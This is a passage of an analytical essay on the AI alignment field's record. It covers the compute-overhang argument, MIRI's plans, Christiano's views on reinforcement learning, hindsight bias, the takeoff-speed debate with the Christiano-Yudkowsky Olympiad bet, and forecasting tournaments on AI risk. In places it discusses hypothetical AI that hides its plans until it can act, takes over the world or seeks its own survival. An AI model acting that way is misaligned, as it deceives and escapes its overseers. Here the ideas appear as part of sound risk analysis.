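If they take the extra step immediately, they reach the dangerous stretch after 10 years and spend four years in it. If they wait until they are inside the stretch to take it, they arrive after 12 years and spend two years in it. Both paths end in year 14, but the first has the real advantage of giving researchers twice as long to study dangerous systems.

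Suppose the early spending also encourages manufacturers to expand, so that the chip supply provides three quarters of a step a year. Developers then reach the dangerous stretch in under seven years and spend about two years and eight months in it. Compared with waiting, they gain eight months inside the stretch but lose more than five years of preparation.

Ngo argues, in effect, that the second calculation is the realistic one. People who wanted to accelerate one input assumed that another would stay scarce. He found safety advocates arguing for faster algorithms, more investment and easier visas for AI researchers, which left very little to hold progress back. Chips were the most likely remaining limit, but their supply also responds to money. AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital projects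 than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. These figures show that the limit on hardware was less rigid than people had assumed, but not how much of the spending would have happened anyway.

Several researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the idea that AI could soon improve its own software very rapidly without more chips. Ngo also argues that, if they are right, a fixed supply of chips would not have slowed the dangerous period. He doesn't expect such rapid improvement himself, so his argument applies only to people who believe both that it could happen and that a limited chip supply would have slowed AI down. Someone who relied on the chip limit in 2020 and later changed their mind was not being inconsistent.

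Ngo himself believed a version of the overhang argument. He recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling him in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help with the overhang. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the stock of hardware Altman had said he wanted to use up. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives, and that he had avoided facing that possibility.

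### MIRI's own plans and the missing counterfactual

Wei Dai, who has criticised MIRI's plans since its early days, thought the first post was too kind to MIRI. Ngo had praised the clarity of the early community and blamed Open Philanthropy for giving MIRI so little money. Dai replied that MIRI had been planning to have a small team, with perhaps a single philosopher, build a self-improving friendly AI. More money in 2016 would have paid for an attempt at that. Dai thinks a deeper explanation than prestige or money is that people are very bad at strategy and philosophy.

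Ngo asked for evidence that the plan still existed in 2016. Dai pointed to statements from about 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and the recollection of a researcher who had worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. Ngo answered that the plan at least failed gracefully, because MIRI never got past the first stage, which was to solve the theory. That is a fair point about how much damage the plan did, but it does not show that MIRI was thinking clearly. Dai's objection changed the history within weeks. In the second post, Ngo mentions that MIRI had used pessimism about prosaic AGI to justify trying to build AGI itself, and refers readers to Dai's comment.

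Other readers asked what the world would have looked like without the alignment researchers. One suggested that capabilities were always going to advance faster because they were easier to advance, and that any warning about AGI would inspire some people to build it. If so, the field may have done about as well as anyone could have. Ngo partly concedes the point. He thinks the journalist Karen Hao is wrong to argue in *Empire of AI* that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, because computing power was getting cheaper anyway. But he says he is not relying on a counterfactual. If two groups each help to cause something bad, both are still responsible, even if either could have done it alone.

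This works for assigning blame, but not for deciding what to do next. Halberstadt argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026) that a safety-minded engineer who turns down a job at a leading company will be replaced by someone equally good who doesn't care about existential risk. Ngo regards "someone else will do it" as one of the field's worst habits. Both could be right, because even if one engineer is easily replaced, a thousand refusals might well leave a company short of talent. Ngo therefore advises people to choose as though they were also deciding for many others.

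Histories like Ngo's also tend to miss the ideas that researchers chose not to publish. One commenter recalled that at a research retreat in early 2023, his group discussed giving language models room to reason, along with other obvious ways to make them more capable. They published none of it and got no credit, and the group later struggled to get funding and keep people. Ngo gives a similar example of a researcher known as Janus, who knew about chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason step by step) more than a year before it became popular. As he understands it, she kept fairly quiet about it for fear of accelerating AI. Papers that sped up capabilities are easy to find a decade later, but ideas that people held back mostly are not, so the record makes the field look more reckless than it was, though nobody knows by how much.

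### Christiano's admission about reinforcement learning

Christiano had already reviewed his own record as of 2023 in a forum comment. After a critic complained that alignment researchers were forgetting how wrong they had been, Christiano summarized what he had written between 2014 and 2020 and invited readers to find quotations that contradicted his summary. He thought his record was "somewhat better" than those of other alignment researchers, and acknowledged that he was a biased reader of his own work.

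Christiano's main admission was that he had been wrong about RL. In 2018 and 2019 he had expected advanced AI to resemble DeepMind's game-playing programs, with RL using the large majority of training compute. He worried that this would make systems much more capable and harder to align. By 2023 developers were instead using most of their compute to teach models to predict text, with a little RL at the end. He wrote that he now thought alignment somewhat easier as a result.

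This is a smaller claim than any of Ngo's, and much easier to check. Christiano could also cite forecasts he had shared in the autumn of 2018. He gave a 7.5% chance that RL on short tasks would produce transformative AI by 2028, and another 7.5% chance that models would be smart enough by then but take some years longer to put to use. So he thought the milder outcome was unlikely, but had not ruled it out.

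Ngo notes that people defended language models as a safer route to AGI than RL, and that alignment researchers at all three leading companies then added RL to language models. He takes this as significant evidence that the defence was insincere. But Christiano mainly feared RL that rewards results over long stretches of activity, whereas RLHF rewards short answers. If his account of the 2018 forecasts is accurate, he was already distinguishing between these kinds of RL years before ChatGPT, so his behaviour is about what one would expect from a sincere person.

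Christiano's admission that he had been wrong soon needed qualifying. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which developers train with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. About a year after Christiano's comment, someone asked him whether he had been less wrong than he thought. He had been, about the importance of RL. His view that RL would take the large majority of the computing budget held up less well. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run RL at the scale of pretraining, which suggests RL took roughly half of the total. Christiano had also said in his comment that he was still scared of RL and thought it might well become more important. A reader who remembered only that he had been wrong would have dropped the worry about a year before it became relevant again. Researchers still need experiments to find out what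 RL actually teaches models to want.

### Hindsight and delayed review

Anyone who writes a retrospective already knows what happened, and this distorts their judgment of what people could have known. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who were told that the British won gave it 57%. Groups who were told that a different outcome had occurred also rated that outcome as more likely. The effect persisted when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result.

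Ngo's treatment of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 may be an example. OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, so the grant looked like about 3% of the total. According to later reporting, OpenAI only ever received about $133 million in donations, which makes the grant more than a fifth. Ngo uses the gap to illustrate how people underestimate their own influence. But the larger share depends on what other donors did afterwards, which Open Philanthropy could hardly have known at the time. It is therefore not a good reason to think the grant was a mistake, though there may be others.

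Independent judges would not remove the problem. In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler calls for objective third parties to re-evaluate potentially every major decision that the people responsible for the grant had a part in. Outsiders would have less reason to protect anyone's reputation, but like Ngo, they would already know how OpenAI turned out.

Records from the time are more useful. While writing the second post, Ngo went back to an old critique of the field's silence about AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He was horrified, and thinks he had been afraid of alienating OpenAI. Earlier in 2026, in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, he had counted his own past efforts to make the field engage with mainstream machine learning concepts as part of a significant mistake. The downvote is better evidence because the forum had stored it, so he didn't have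 to rely on memory. Records can also help correct accusations. Ngo accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how language models improve with scale, but withdrew the accusation when readers showed him further evidence.

Every winter, LessWrong users review posts from the previous calendar year. They nominate posts, write reviews of them, and vote on which have proved most valuable. An author can use the review to say what no longer seems right. Waiting gives excitement time to fade and lets readers see whether anyone has used the ideas.

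It is hard to tell from the results how often the review overturns a first impression, because a popular post that misses the top fifty may have lost its readers' confidence or may just have faced strong competition. Hubinger's post on the difficulty of alignment had 416 points about a year after he published it, a high score for the site. A prediction market linked from the top of the page gave it a 25% chance of reaching the top fifty for 2025. The market at least records what people expected before the vote. But voters know what has happened since a post appeared, so they are as exposed to hindsight bias as Ngo is.

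Ngo would like people to state their cruxes publicly when they make an important decision, and to say so later if events disprove those beliefs or they change their minds. He thinks that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, the company's employees and the rest of the field could have responded properly when Anthropic began advancing them. Ngo knows of no employee who publicly resigned over the change.

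## Mapping a disagreement and betting on it: the dispute over takeoff speed

Ngo wants people to publish their cruxes, but first they have to know what these are. Two people can argue about AI for years and only state their conclusions. Alignment researchers have tried to identify the cruxes with structured conversations and diagrams, and one group of management scholars has used language models to look for them in podcast transcripts.

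Much of this effort has gone into the dispute over takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes years, researchers can study AI that is already dangerous and fix what goes wrong, but if it takes days, a solution has to work the first time. Early arguments about AI risk generally assumed a fast takeoff, so a good deal of older research depends on that assumption.

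### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, developed a method called double crux. When CFAR first explained it publicly in 2016, it offered the explanation as a folk recipe that was still changing. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a later version for the organisation's handbook, starts with two people who disagree about some statement A. A double crux is another statement, B, about which they also disagree and which could change either person's mind about A. They look for it in five steps:

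1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete by defining the terms and choosing specific test cases.
3. Have each person list their own cruxes, then compare the lists for overlap.
4. Imagine learning the answer to B, and check whether it would really change anyone's mind about A.
5. Repeat with B, until they reach something they can look up or test.

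Sabien counts it as a success if they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about A. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and should not otherwise.

In an example with invented numbers, two researchers agree that a fast takeoff is 70% likely if an AI can redesign itself and 10% likely if it can't. One thinks self-redesign is 80% likely, so their estimate for a fast takeoff is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58%. The other thinks it is 20% likely, which gives 22%. Their whole disagreement comes from whether an AI can redesign itself. But if they also disagreed about the 70% and the 10%, they might be just as far apart after learning the answer.

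Sabien acknowledges that nobody has formally studied whether the method works. It can only turn up beliefs that one of the participants already holds. One reader who had seen this go wrong compared the sessions he had joined to people with no medical training debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly, searching their own beliefs for a crux and never opening a textbook.

### Maps of linked hypotheses

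In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019) tried to show in one diagram how the arguments connect, whereas a conversation follows one line of argument at a time. Each hypothesis is a question in a box, with arrows to the other hypotheses, research strategies and disaster scenarios that a yes or a no would favour. The arrows represent evidence, so a reader can accept a hypothesis and still reject what it points to.

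Two of the boxes concern takeoff. One is about whether capabilities will jump on the way to the first AGI that acts like an agent with goals, most likely because of a new algorithm or a sudden increase in resources. The other is about whether they will jump afterwards, most likely because the AI improves itself. Writers had often conflated the two in published arguments, although a person can easily expect one jump without the other.

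Cottier and Shah also noted that support for a fast takeoff seemed to have fallen a lot in the few years before 2019. They named the writing of Christiano and of the researcher Katja Grace as a key influence, but couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds or new people had joined the field. The same uncertainty makes it hard to judge whether any field has corrected itself.

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) rebuilt the diagram in software that accepts probabilities. The team planned to have experts estimate the probability of each hypothesis, given the hypotheses that feed into it, and to have the program calculate how likely various catastrophes were. The team also divided takeoff further into four questions: whether there will be an intelligence explosion, whether progress will jump near human level, how fast the economy will grow, and whether many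 systems or only a few will have the most advanced capabilities.

Maps like these go out of date. In October 2021, a reader of Cottier and Shah's post started to rebuild the diagram with a tool for calculating beliefs and found that arrows were missing, such as one between the hypothesis that current machine learning scales up to AGI and the scenario of many powerful AIs. The reader then asked whether anyone still used the map for their actual views or plans.

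A deeper limitation is that the boxes come from the mapmakers' initial framing. Cottier and Shah deliberately left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among safety researchers, including the complexity of value. None of their hypotheses concerned what a machine trained mostly on human text would be like, although OpenAI had announced GPT-2 six months earlier. A map is good at showing where people differ within a framing, but an outdated assumption that everyone shares probably won't get a box.

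### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement without recruiting participants, using transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which many prominent people in AI have appeared. The first version classified the premises of guests' arguments as definitional, factual, causal or moral. A September 2026 revision separates forecasts from claims about the present and calls the moral group "evaluative".

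Two language models each extracted the arguments, and a third reconciled their versions. The models then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, making 9,182 pairs. In 82% of these, the conclusions contradicted each other. For each such pair, the models listed the premises that clashed and identified the "root" clashes, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

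If people simply disagreed in proportion to what they talked about, the two columns below would match.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

So the guests mostly agreed on present facts and on what would be bad, but disagreed about how AI works and what will happen. For example, LeCun thinks the risks are manageable and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. One of their three root disagreements is the takeoff question, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Settling it would also resolve four of their other disagreements.

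Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments. But the method depends heavily on inference, because 76% of conclusions across all the topics rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Koçak and colleagues also point out that the reasons people give for a belief may not be why they hold it. A root disagreement is a clash between two stated premises. It is a crux only if resolving it could change someone's mind, which a transcript can't show.

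### The argument about takeoff

The dispute over takeoff speed was already old when Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about it directly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson took the gradual side in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, expecting AI to transform the world the way farming and industry had. In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on a 2018 essay by Christiano, and the two then continued the argument in an online chat.

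Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. Christiano thought that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the whole series fits into a year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

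Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have enormous effects because developers try to make their systems useful. If someone can raise the money for an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on one that would merely transform it. By the time AI becomes dangerous, any project hoping to leap ahead will also be competing with an industry that has spent trillions on research.

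Yudkowsky replied that a machine with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. One of his examples was the first nuclear reactor. In a chain reaction, the number of neutrons is multiplied by some factor each round. If the factor is 0.999, the number falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 rounds. If it is 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. A reactor just below the threshold is therefore useless as a power source, even though its engineering is nearly the same as that of one just above it. He argued similarly that an AI that can hide 95% of its plans will wait, while one that can hide all of them will act.

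They also disagreed about what the difference between humans and chimpanzees implies for AI. A modest amount of evolution separates human brains from chimpanzee brains, but only humans build spaceships. Christiano thought this told us little, since evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky thought it showed that a small change in design can produce very general abilities, whatever the design was being optimized for.

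Neither argument establishes where the threshold is. The reactor example shows that small improvements can have abrupt effects, but not that AI research is such a case or how much AI will have done before it reaches the threshold. Christiano's point about incentives is more relevant because it concerns AI developers in particular, but it provides little evidence about an ability that appears all at once.

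### Why they could not find a test

Christiano wanted to bet with Yudkowsky, who had been saying that people with Christiano's sort of view were repeatedly "caught flat-footed" by events. Christiano answered that this criticism only makes sense from someone who makes predictions. Yudkowsky said that his confident claims were about what happens after AI has become very powerful. Before then he expected turbulence, a prediction that is consistent with almost any news.

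They also disagreed about what to measure. Christiano proposed tracking how much computing power a given task needs as methods improve, or how quickly the quality of results rises when spending is held constant. Yudkowsky thought the first would be nice to know but doubted that it bore on anything important. He saw OpenAI's coding model Codex as a tool that had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level, while Christiano saw it as an almost useless demo that would improve steadily.

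They did disagree clearly about future spending on AI. Christiano expected companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, with trillions in investment and a huge expansion of chip manufacturing, all before the decisive period. He estimated that spending at the time was around $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. Yudkowsky said this future sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, but he wanted something they could bet on sooner.

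Some of Yudkowsky's other suggestions misjudged what Christiano believed. He thought a $10 trillion training run was more likely under Christiano's view than his own, but Christiano did not expect one until after people had faced the danger. Christiano did expect rapid economic growth, but Yudkowsky could win a bet against it only when the world was about to end, so he would have trouble collecting. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the transcripts, the participants tended to talk past each other and struggled to find cruxes or predictions that would test their views.

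Without an agreed test, Christiano and Yudkowsky judged new results as they came out. In October 2021 Yudkowsky counted one result as an "iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later, in another conversation with Christiano, he brought up EfficientZero, a program reported to learn Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He thought that the report, if true, straightforwardly falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Nobody had said in advance which results would count, so the Duhem problem fully applied.

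### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to put numbers on only one disagreement, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems. The forecasting site Metaculus gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025. Yudkowsky thought computer theorem-proving might advance suddenly, and he doubled that figure. Christiano started below 4%, but went up to 8% after reading through ten years of past problems and finding that four correct solutions were sometimes enough for gold.

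In early 2022 Christiano wrote down the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to score high enough for a gold medal, under the usual time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem; Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

They were betting for credibility and not money, and the stakes follow from the likelihood ratio. One bit of evidence is an observation that doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another, so the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

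- if an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit;
- if none does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

Someone who initially trusted the two forecasters equally would become 67% confident in Yudkowsky's view after a gold medal, or 52% confident in Christiano's after four years without one. The second shift is much smaller because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely.

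Christiano first wrote that Yudkowsky's weight should double if an AI won. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, since neither had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the claim to a footnote. The factor of two compares the two forecasts, and it is evidence about the two worldviews only to the extent that the forecasts came from them. A forecast made by doubling the Metaculus estimate probably had little to do with a theory of intelligence.

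He also wrote down how a gold would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The change for hard takeoff multiplies the odds by 2.3, which is slightly more than one bit of evidence. We can also work out what his probability of a hard takeoff should have been without a gold, because his probabilities after the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, must average to his current 30%. He gave gold 8%, so 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × *x* = 30%, and *x* is about 28%.

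### What the gold medal taught

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The prediction market on the bet resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament had also thought a gold-level result unlikely.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal was nearly uninformative because of an odd set of problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates Olympiad problems on a scale on which 50 is "brutal". He rated the five that the models solved at 25 or below. The sixth was a 50, only the third such problem since 2000, and no AI solved it. Google's AlphaProof had already solved a 40 at the 2024 Olympiad, and in May 2025 another Google model had solved a 30 from the US national competition. The result therefore placed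 the new models between "medium" and "brutal", where earlier results had already placed AI. Epoch AI did credit the new models with reliability, since they had one attempt at each problem and made no logical errors in the five they solved.

Yudkowsky still earns his bit. Epoch AI was asking what someone who knew about the models of June 2025 should have learned in July, while the bet compares the result with what two people expected more than three years earlier. Most of the surprise had already come gradually, with AlphaProof and its successors.

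A fairer complaint is that the result owed something to luck. Christiano had warned that four attempts gave an AI a good chance of getting an easy exam, and 2025 was one of only two years since 2000 with at least five problems rated 25 or below. He had also said he would update less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. However, the winners were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, not the kind of specialised program that commenters in 2022 had worried might narrowly win gold by working mechanically through geometry and equations.

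### Did the bet track the crux?

Christiano had doubts about this from the start. He said a gold would provide little evidence about deep facts about intelligence, whether trends are a good guide (theorem proving barely had a trend), or whether progress is smooth in fields that already attract a lot of money (theorem proving had attracted little). These are close to the questions he and Yudkowsky had been arguing about. When the result came in, one commenter admitted to having lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

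By Sabien's definition, the bet was at most half of a double crux. Christiano said in advance that a gold would make him take a hard takeoff more seriously. Nothing suggests that four years without one would have changed Yudkowsky's view, since he himself gave that outcome a probability of 84%. Even for Christiano's supporters, one bit of evidence is not much, because someone who is 90% confident needs just over three bits of contrary evidence to reach even odds. Christiano said he would have preferred a bigger portfolio of bets.

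The bet favored Yudkowsky, but Ngo sides with Christiano. In the second post of *What just happened?*, he writes that events have "vindicated" Christiano's arguments for a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally predicted. Ngo gives no calculation, but the investment figures he reports elsewhere in the post support him. AI spending makes up a large part of US economic growth, which is much closer to the future Yudkowsky nearly ruled out than to a quiet economy followed by sudden disaster.

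Yet Christiano and Yudkowsky never put probabilities on investment. Christiano suggested betting on whether anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run, and assumed that he thought this much more likely than Yudkowsky did. If Christiano had said 60% and Yudkowsky 20%, such a run would have gained Christiano log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, more than he lost on the Olympiad. A reader who looks only at the recorded bet would conclude that the evidence since 2021 favours Yudkowsky, mainly because the Olympiad was the question they managed to agree terms on.

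Yudkowsky could also say that the test hasn't happened yet. He allowed in 2021 that AIs short of human generality might "hang around for a few years" first, and he never gave a date by which a slow lead-up would count against him. World output has not doubled in four years, so Christiano's criterion hasn't been met either. Ngo is comparing the record with what Yudkowsky originally predicted, which is easier to refute than his 2021 position.

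### A joint statement

By 2025 two new essays represented opposing sides of a related dispute. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. The scenario has since been checked against events. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. In November 2025 authors from both sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

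The two sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", which means roughly an AI that can do whatever people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. Sabien's method aims for shared if-then statements like these, which leave the two sides arguing about whether and when the condition will come true. Both accepted that strong AGI might not arrive this decade. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret.

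Both sides expected AI to top most existing benchmarks soon, but thought it might still fail at mundane tasks. They would therefore have learned almost nothing from another bet like the one on the Olympiad, because the result was about equally likely on either view. They would learn more from bets on how much AI speeds up AI research, or on how long employers take to hand over work that a model can already do, though both are much harder to score than an exam.

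## Two studies of forecasters and AI experts who disagree

After years of argument, Christiano and Yudkowsky had agreed on terms for only one bet. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, has tried to find out why larger groups disagree about AI. In 2022 it ran a tournament for 169 people. In 2023 it spent eight weeks helping 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI find questions that might change their minds.

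Both studies compare experts with superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy, mostly on questions about politics and world affairs that came due within two years. Most superforecasters have no special knowledge of AI, while the experts generally know the subject but have no comparable forecasting record. It is therefore unclear which group to believe about the year 2100.

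*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), published shortly before the first study began, explains why an ordinary forecasting tournament can't settle this disagreement. Feedback about accuracy arrives too slowly, and it is hard to find short-term questions that stand in for the long-term outcome. If someone gives human extinction a 5% chance by 2100, nobody can score that forecast this century.

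### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally saw what another team had written.

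The organisers could not pay people for being right about 2100, so they instead offered bonuses for explanations that persuaded others and made their forecasts more accurate, and for correctly predicting what the other participants would forecast.

The median estimates were far apart. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Cause and group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
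|---|---|---|
| Any cause, experts | 20% | 6% |
| Any cause, superforecasters | 9% | 1% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The gap was widest for AI and narrowest for nuclear war. People who were more worried about AI were also, on average, more worried about pandemics and nuclear weapons, so their estimates partly reflected a general view of how dangerous the world is.

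The institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Several participants offered explanations in the discussion below the announcement. One remembered his teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and often waited more than a week for anyone to respond to his notes. By then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another said he had learned a lot from conversations in the past but never from a comment thread. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

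The way the organisers asked for a probability may also have affected the answers. In a separate survey of the public, people's estimates of the probability of extinction were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format mattered less for experts, who already had views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested that. Even a much weaker version of the effect could account for the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

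The forecasters most worried about AI and those least worried largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, which made their disagreement more puzzling. They expected much the same things over the next few years but drew different conclusions about the end of the century.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

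To compare forecasters fairly, an organiser needs a scoring rule under which people do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. One such rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it 50% scores −1 in base 2, and one who gave it 25% scores −2, so each halving of the probability lowers the score by one bit. Forecasters who are nearly certain and wrong are penalised severely. The institute expressed its overall results in standard deviations from the median participant, which puts questions about dollars, tonnes and exam scores on one scale.

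By that measure, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were nearly equal. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

The groups did differ on AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened on three benchmarks (standard tests for language models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with the experts' advantage in bits.

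| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

Both groups underestimated AI, but superforecasters did so by much more. The experts' four advantages add up to 6 bits, or odds of about 65 to 1. Those odds overstate the evidence that the experts understood AI better, because the four results were not independent. All of them depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who was wrong about that would have missed on all four.

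The superforecasters made up for this with better forecasts on other questions. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, but the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. In these examples, the superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI because they expected less change than the experts did.

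Expecting little change was a good strategy overall. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat an algorithm that assumes nothing will change, or another that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

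The institute had hoped to find out whether people who forecast well in the short term are more or less worried about the long term. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of risk were all close to zero. This is the most important result for the dispute about AI, because it means neither pessimists nor sceptics can dismiss the other side as bad forecasters. But if a score mostly rewards people for expecting the world to stay as it is, it is a poor test of who would foresee an unprecedented event. Also, only a few of the 38 questions were about AI.

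More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament said the two sides had barely engaged with each other, and that the experts best able to make the case for worrying about AI had not taken part. The institute responded with an adversarial collaboration. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered this method out of frustration with debates in which scholars talked past each other and cited only evidence that suited them. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists its main steps: identify exactly where the sides disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve the dispute, gather that evidence together, and publish the results whoever turns out to be right.

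The institute's participants could complete only the first two steps, because the evidence they needed did not exist yet. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

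For this study, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. From April to the end of May 2023, participants read background material, argued on a private forum and had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. On each call, they had to summarise the other person's view before looking for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

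The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take notice. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited the reaction of policymakers and the public. One sceptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher, and another was correcting a typing error.

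A few changes did come from the exchange. One sceptic raised an estimate after discussing instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The sceptic later lowered it because they expected regulation to hold back open-source AI. A concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning that the arrival of modern humans had been less deadly for other human species than the participant had thought.

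Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written for itself. Both said that the sceptics' case rested on how many things would have to go wrong and how hard it is to kill everyone. But as a reader of the institute's summary noticed, the sceptics' list left out the concerned group's argument that many things must go *right* for humanity to survive. The two sides agreed that long chains of events are unlikely, but disagreed about whether survival or extinction requires one.

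### Ranking questions by how much they should change a mind

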